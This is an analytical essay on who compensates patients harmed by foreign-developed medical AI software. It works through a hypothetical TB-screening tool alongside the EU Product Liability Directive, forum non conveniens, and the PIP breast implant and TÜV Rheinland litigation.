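An order to correct the software does not compensate patients the software has already harmed. In the EU, their main route to compensation will be *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's recitals treat AI developers as manufacturers. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

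Suppose the TB software first goes on sale in Portugal in 2027, and in 2029 it clears a woman who has TB. The developer has no office in the EU. She can sue the developer, the importer or the authorised representative, and does not have to show that the importer or representative did anything wrong. If another company's AI model within the product caused the defect, she can usually sue that company too.

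The Directive aims to ensure that a victim can always claim from someone inside the EU, EUbusiness reports, but it may not achieve this for software. If there is no importer or representative, the victim can turn to a "fulfilment service provider", which the Directive defines by tasks such as warehousing, packaging and dispatching. That definition works for goods sent by post, but nobody packs or dispatches an app that a patient downloads from a developer's website.

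Once the Portuguese patient has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose necessary and proportionate evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present that evidence in an understandable form, which is useful for material such as log files.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer withholds that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A missed shadow on an X-ray is hardly an obvious malfunction, so she may depend more on the presumption for cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In those cases, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

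A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after it sold the product. A software developer cannot use this defence if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the developer learned in 2028 that its software missed too many cases on portable machines and did nothing, it could be liable for the woman's missed diagnosis in 2029. However, releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

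The injured patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. No contract can take these rights away. The developer can't reduce what it owes her by showing that the clinic contributed to the harm.

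The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not the harm to a job applicant whom recruitment software rejected because of his ethnicity. Products on the market before 9 December stay under the 1985 rules, and courts will have to decide when an update is large enough to make an old product a new one.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for fault-based claims, including those against deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A patient who blames a hospital for misusing the software therefore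 still depends on national law.

### Suing in the developer's country

A patient in B may have none of this help. She can sue the developer in B's courts, but if the developer has no money in B, she will have to ask A's courts to enforce the judgment. She can instead sue in A from the start.

If A is the United States, the judge may decline the case under a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*, even though the court has jurisdiction. The judge asks whether another country's courts could hear the case adequately. If so, the judge weighs practical matters, such as where the witnesses and documents are, and public ones, such as which country's law applies and which country has the greater interest in the dispute.

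The leading case is *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1981. A small plane crashed in Scotland, killing the pilot and five passengers, all Scottish. The representative of the five passengers' estates sued the American makers of the plane and its propeller in the United States. The Court upheld the dismissal. It held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than a local claimant's, and that less favourable law in the other country is ordinarily not a strong reason to keep the case.

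The developer of the TB software would have a decent argument for dismissal, because the patient, the nurse, the X-ray machine and the laboratory are all in B. The patient would answer that the training data, the test results and the people who chose the cut-off are in A. Judges can make dismissal conditional on the developer accepting the authority of B's courts, as American judges did when they sent the claims over the Bhopal gas disaster to India.

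European courts are more open to her. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that a court in a member state cannot use this doctrine to refuse a case against a company based in that state. But under EU rules, the court would usually apply B's law, because she lives in B and the developer sold the software there. So even if she sued a French developer in France, she might not benefit from the new Directive's presumptions.

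If the developer is American, a person harmed in another country can sue at home and also ask a US court to order the developer to hand over its logs and test results. A federal statute allows such orders for foreign lawsuits, but the judge has discretion to refuse.

### The PIP breast implants

The scandal over breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how long such claims can take. Mediapart estimates that it affected 300,000 women in 65 countries, including more than 42,000 in Britain and 30,000 in France. About nine in ten therefore lived outside France, whose regulator was responsible for the factory.

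In October 1997, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French implant maker. TÜV's certificates allowed PIP to sell throughout the EU. The FDA inspected PIP's factory in May 2000 and sent the company a warning about its saline implants in June. According to AFP's *US warned French implant maker as far back as 2000* (2011), the FDA wrote that the faults it had found "may be symptomatic of serious underlying problems" in the company's manufacturing.

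The FDA made the letter public, but in 2011 it could not confirm that it had told France. *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), a report by the French device regulator Afssaps and the health ministry, states that French authorities did not know about the letter at the time. Yukhananov reports that an Afssaps spokeswoman told Reuters the FDA had no obligation to send the letter unless there was a health risk.

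The letter would not necessarily have exposed the fraud, because PIP only began to fill its silicone implants with an unapproved gel in October 2002, more than two years later. It was still a good reason to watch the factory closely, and there were others. The French health ministry had received anonymous complaints in 1996 that PIP was not reporting incidents and recalls. In December 2000, the regulator suspended PIP's silicone implants for several months because the company had not supplied enough safety data.

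Inspections after 2002 did not stop the fraud either. Auditors from Australia's regulator, the TGA, visited the factory for three days in November 2003, according to its *Conformity Assessment Audit Deficiency Report*. TÜV Rheinland came regularly but always announced its visits, and PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel when they knew auditors were coming.

But they did not falsify the records of the approved gel. In 2004, PIP bought none of it yet made about 20,000 implants, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases. An auditor who compared the two figures would have seen that something was wrong.

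The French regulator noticed an unusual number of ruptures in late 2009. It inspected PIP's factory in March 2010, found the wrong gel, and suspended the sale, export and use of the implants on 29 March. PIP went into liquidation the next day, so the company most responsible had little money to compensate the women it had harmed.

After several insurers refused to cover PIP, a French authority ordered one to do so in 2005. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *TUV Rheinland LGA Products and Allianz IARD* (2020) describes a policy that covered only harm that occurred in France, so it didn't help women abroad. A German patient argued that this limit discriminated by nationality. The court held that the EU's general ban on such discrimination did not apply to the limit, according to the European Ombudsman's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case TÜV Rheinland LGA Products*. EU device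 law now requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability under EU product liability law, but this doesn't guarantee cover for patients in B.

### The lawsuits against the certifier

Many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland instead. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and claimed €40,000. German judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a certifier's duties were. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court ruled that a certifier has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations if evidence suggests that a device may not comply with the rules. The court added that the certifier's role is to protect patients, but that national law determines when it must compensate them.

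National courts then reached different decisions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In 2018, France's Cour de cassation overturned a judgment that had favoured the certifier. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the certifier's subcontractor said it had checked PIP's raw-material records, so the two companies should have investigated further.

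Two French appeal courts found the certifier TÜV Rheinland liable in 2021. *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021) reports that the court accepted claims from 13,456 women and awarded each a provisional €3,000, about €40 million in total. The court rejected 6,205 others, almost a third of the total, because their documents did not show that they had the certified model. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) awarded provisional sums of €3,000 to €6,000. It limited TÜV Rheinland's liability to September 2006 through April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

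In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in the Aix case but cancelled the part on damages. The Aix judges had held the certifier responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although they also found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The case then went to the appeal court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two rulings from 2024 that also accept that the certifier can be liable.

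TÜV Rheinland disagrees, pointing out in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud, and that its job was to check procedures, not test implants. The argument has some merit, but the 2004 purchase records were part of what TÜV Rheinland's auditors said they had checked. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warns certifiers that a manufacturer's fraud may be no defence if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it.

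The rulings are encouraging for patients far from a developer, since the claimants in the Aix case included foreign women and companies that had distributed the implants. They also show that such patients need to keep a record of the product used in their care. A woman with an implant may have a card naming the model, but a patient in B has no record of which software version analyzed her X-ray unless the clinic makes one.

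Under *Schmitt*, a certifier must investigate once there is evidence of a problem, but evidence from B may never reach it. The certifier could keep renewing the TB software's certificate in good faith while B's clinics missed 30% of cases. B's regulator should therefore send its follow-up results to the certifier as well as the developer, so that neither can later claim not to have known.

### Who answers for relying on a foreign approval

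WHO's definition of reliance keeps B's regulator accountable for approving the software. If B could blame A, and A could reply that it had approved the software only for A's hospitals, nobody would be answerable for the clinics. The rule may still seem unfair, since B's officials had not seen A's full file and had only two reviewers.

Britain faced a similar question over PIP, because the implants had reached British patients under TÜV Rheinland's certificate. A parliamentary committee criticised the Department of Health and the MHRA for reacting too slowly after March 2010. The department rejected this, calling their actions "reasonable and proportionate". According to the UK government's *Review into PiP implants published*, a minister's review also found that the regulator had acted appropriately, but that it should find better ways to gather evidence on device safety.

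So officials had to defend what they did with the evidence they had and explain why they did not have more. B could hold its regulator to the same standard. The regulator could not have found a mistake hidden in A's confidential file, but it knew that B's clinics used portable machines and could have asked whether anyone had tested the software on them.

B's regulator could make this easier to judge by publishing a page with each approval that lists what the regulator accepted from A, what it checked itself and what nobody had checked. For the TB software, the last item would have been accuracy on portable X-ray machines. A doctor or journalist in B could then have asked about it before the first missed case.

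### What the home regulator owes patients abroad

A's regulator has the file, the expertise and legal power over the developer, but it currently owes patients in B very little. The AI Act applies to some foreign companies, but it covers "affected persons" only if they are located in the EU, according to the text on ETO AGORA. In the United States, the law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes injuries suffered abroad, even if officials made the careless decision in Washington.

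Home authorities have sometimes protected foreign patients anyway. France's 2010 suspension covered exports of PIP's implants as well as domestic sales. A 1996 French order suspended exports of most implants not filled with saline, but exempted those that the destination country had authorised. This exemption leaves the decision to the importing country, but it protects patients only if that country makes its own assessment. If the importing country bases its approval on the exporting country's, each could end up relying on the other.

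The strongest objection to giving a home regulator a general duty to protect foreign users is that its own public funds it and can replace the ministers in charge, while patients in B can do neither. If A's regulator had to choose between investigating a fault in A and one in B, A's parliament would expect it to put A first. The regulator also knows too little about B to judge whether B's clinics would be better off without the software.

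A duty to inform avoids most of this. The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on hazardous chemicals, requires a country that has banned or severely restricted a chemical at home to notify the importing country before its companies export it. A similar rule for AI devices would require A to tell every relying regulator when it restricts a product, and to answer their questions within a fixed time. This would add little work. Developers had recalled fewer than one in 20 of the AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied, so the FDA would have had few notices to send.

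If A also received failure reports from B, as aviation authorities do from importing countries, it should publish the number of reports and its response to them each year. A's parliament would probably want to know that a product used in A's hospitals was failing elsewhere, even if it didn't care about patients in B.

### What a patient in B could prove

The woman in B was found to have advanced TB eight months after the software cleared her X-ray. She can probably show that she is ill and that the clinic screened her. Showing that the defect caused her harm is harder, because the software misses 10% of cases even in A.

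B's follow-up study found that the software missed 60 cases among 200 people with TB. At A's miss rate of 10%, it would have missed 20. If a patient whose case was missed knows nothing more about her own result, the chance that she is one of the 40 extra cases is 40 ÷ 60, or 67%. That might be enough, since many courts ask whether something is more likely than not. But if the software had missed 18% of cases in B, the chance would be only (18 − 10) ÷ 18, or 44%, and every patient could lose, although the defect had harmed almost half of them. This argument works only if B's miss rate is more than double A's.

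Her score would be much better evidence. The clinics used a cut-off of 50, and a cut-off of 30 would have matched A's results. If the log shows that she scored 38, the clinics would have sent her for a laboratory test under the lower cut-off. If she scored 12, the lower cut-off would not have helped her.

She must also prove what would have happened next. Suppose the laboratory test had a 90% chance of finding her TB, and earlier treatment then had a 70% chance of preventing the lasting damage. Without the score, her chance of avoiding the damage is 67% × 90% × 70%, or 42%. With a score of 38, it is 63%. A court might not multiply probabilities this way, but the log could decide her case.

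She has several possible defendants:

| Whom she could sue | Where | What she would have to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | B | A defect or fault under B's law | The developer may have no assets in B |
| Developer | A | The same, often still under B's law | Cost, and possible dismissal if A is the United States |
| Local representative or importer | B | That B's law makes it liable for the product | It may have little money or insurance |
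| Clinic or health ministry | B | That it should have adjusted the cut-off | It followed the developer's default, and may have legal immunity |
| B's regulator | B | That it approved the software unlawfully or carelessly | Many countries protect regulators from such claims |
| Certifier, if there was one | The certifier's country | That it ignored evidence of a problem | Nobody may have sent it B's evidence |
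| A's regulator | A | That it owed her a duty | It probably didn't, and US law bars claims for injuries abroad |

Her best legal case is probably against the developer, which chose the default cut-off and knew, or could have found out, that portable machines might need a different one, but a case against someone in B would be easier to bring. If her claim is worth $10,000 and a lawsuit in A costs $200,000, no lawyer will take her claim on its own. The 40 extra patients from the ten clinics could bring a joint claim worth $400,000, if A's courts allow it and someone can find them all.

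B can remove several of these obstacles before it buys the software. The purchase contract could require the developer to accept B's courts for patients' claims, give each patient her score and software version on request, and hold insurance that covers harm in B. PIP's policy shows why the insurance requirement should name B. The contract should also let patients enforce these terms themselves, because a ministry that shares the blame may choose not to enforce them.

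Compensating patients would still cost more than lowering the cut-off. If each of the 200 extra patients missed in a year received $5,000, compensation would total $1 million. Lowering the cut-off to 30 in all 50 clinics would require about 6,800 more laboratory tests a year, which would cost $68,000 at $10 each. B could require the developer to pay for those tests until it supplies a version that works on portable machines.
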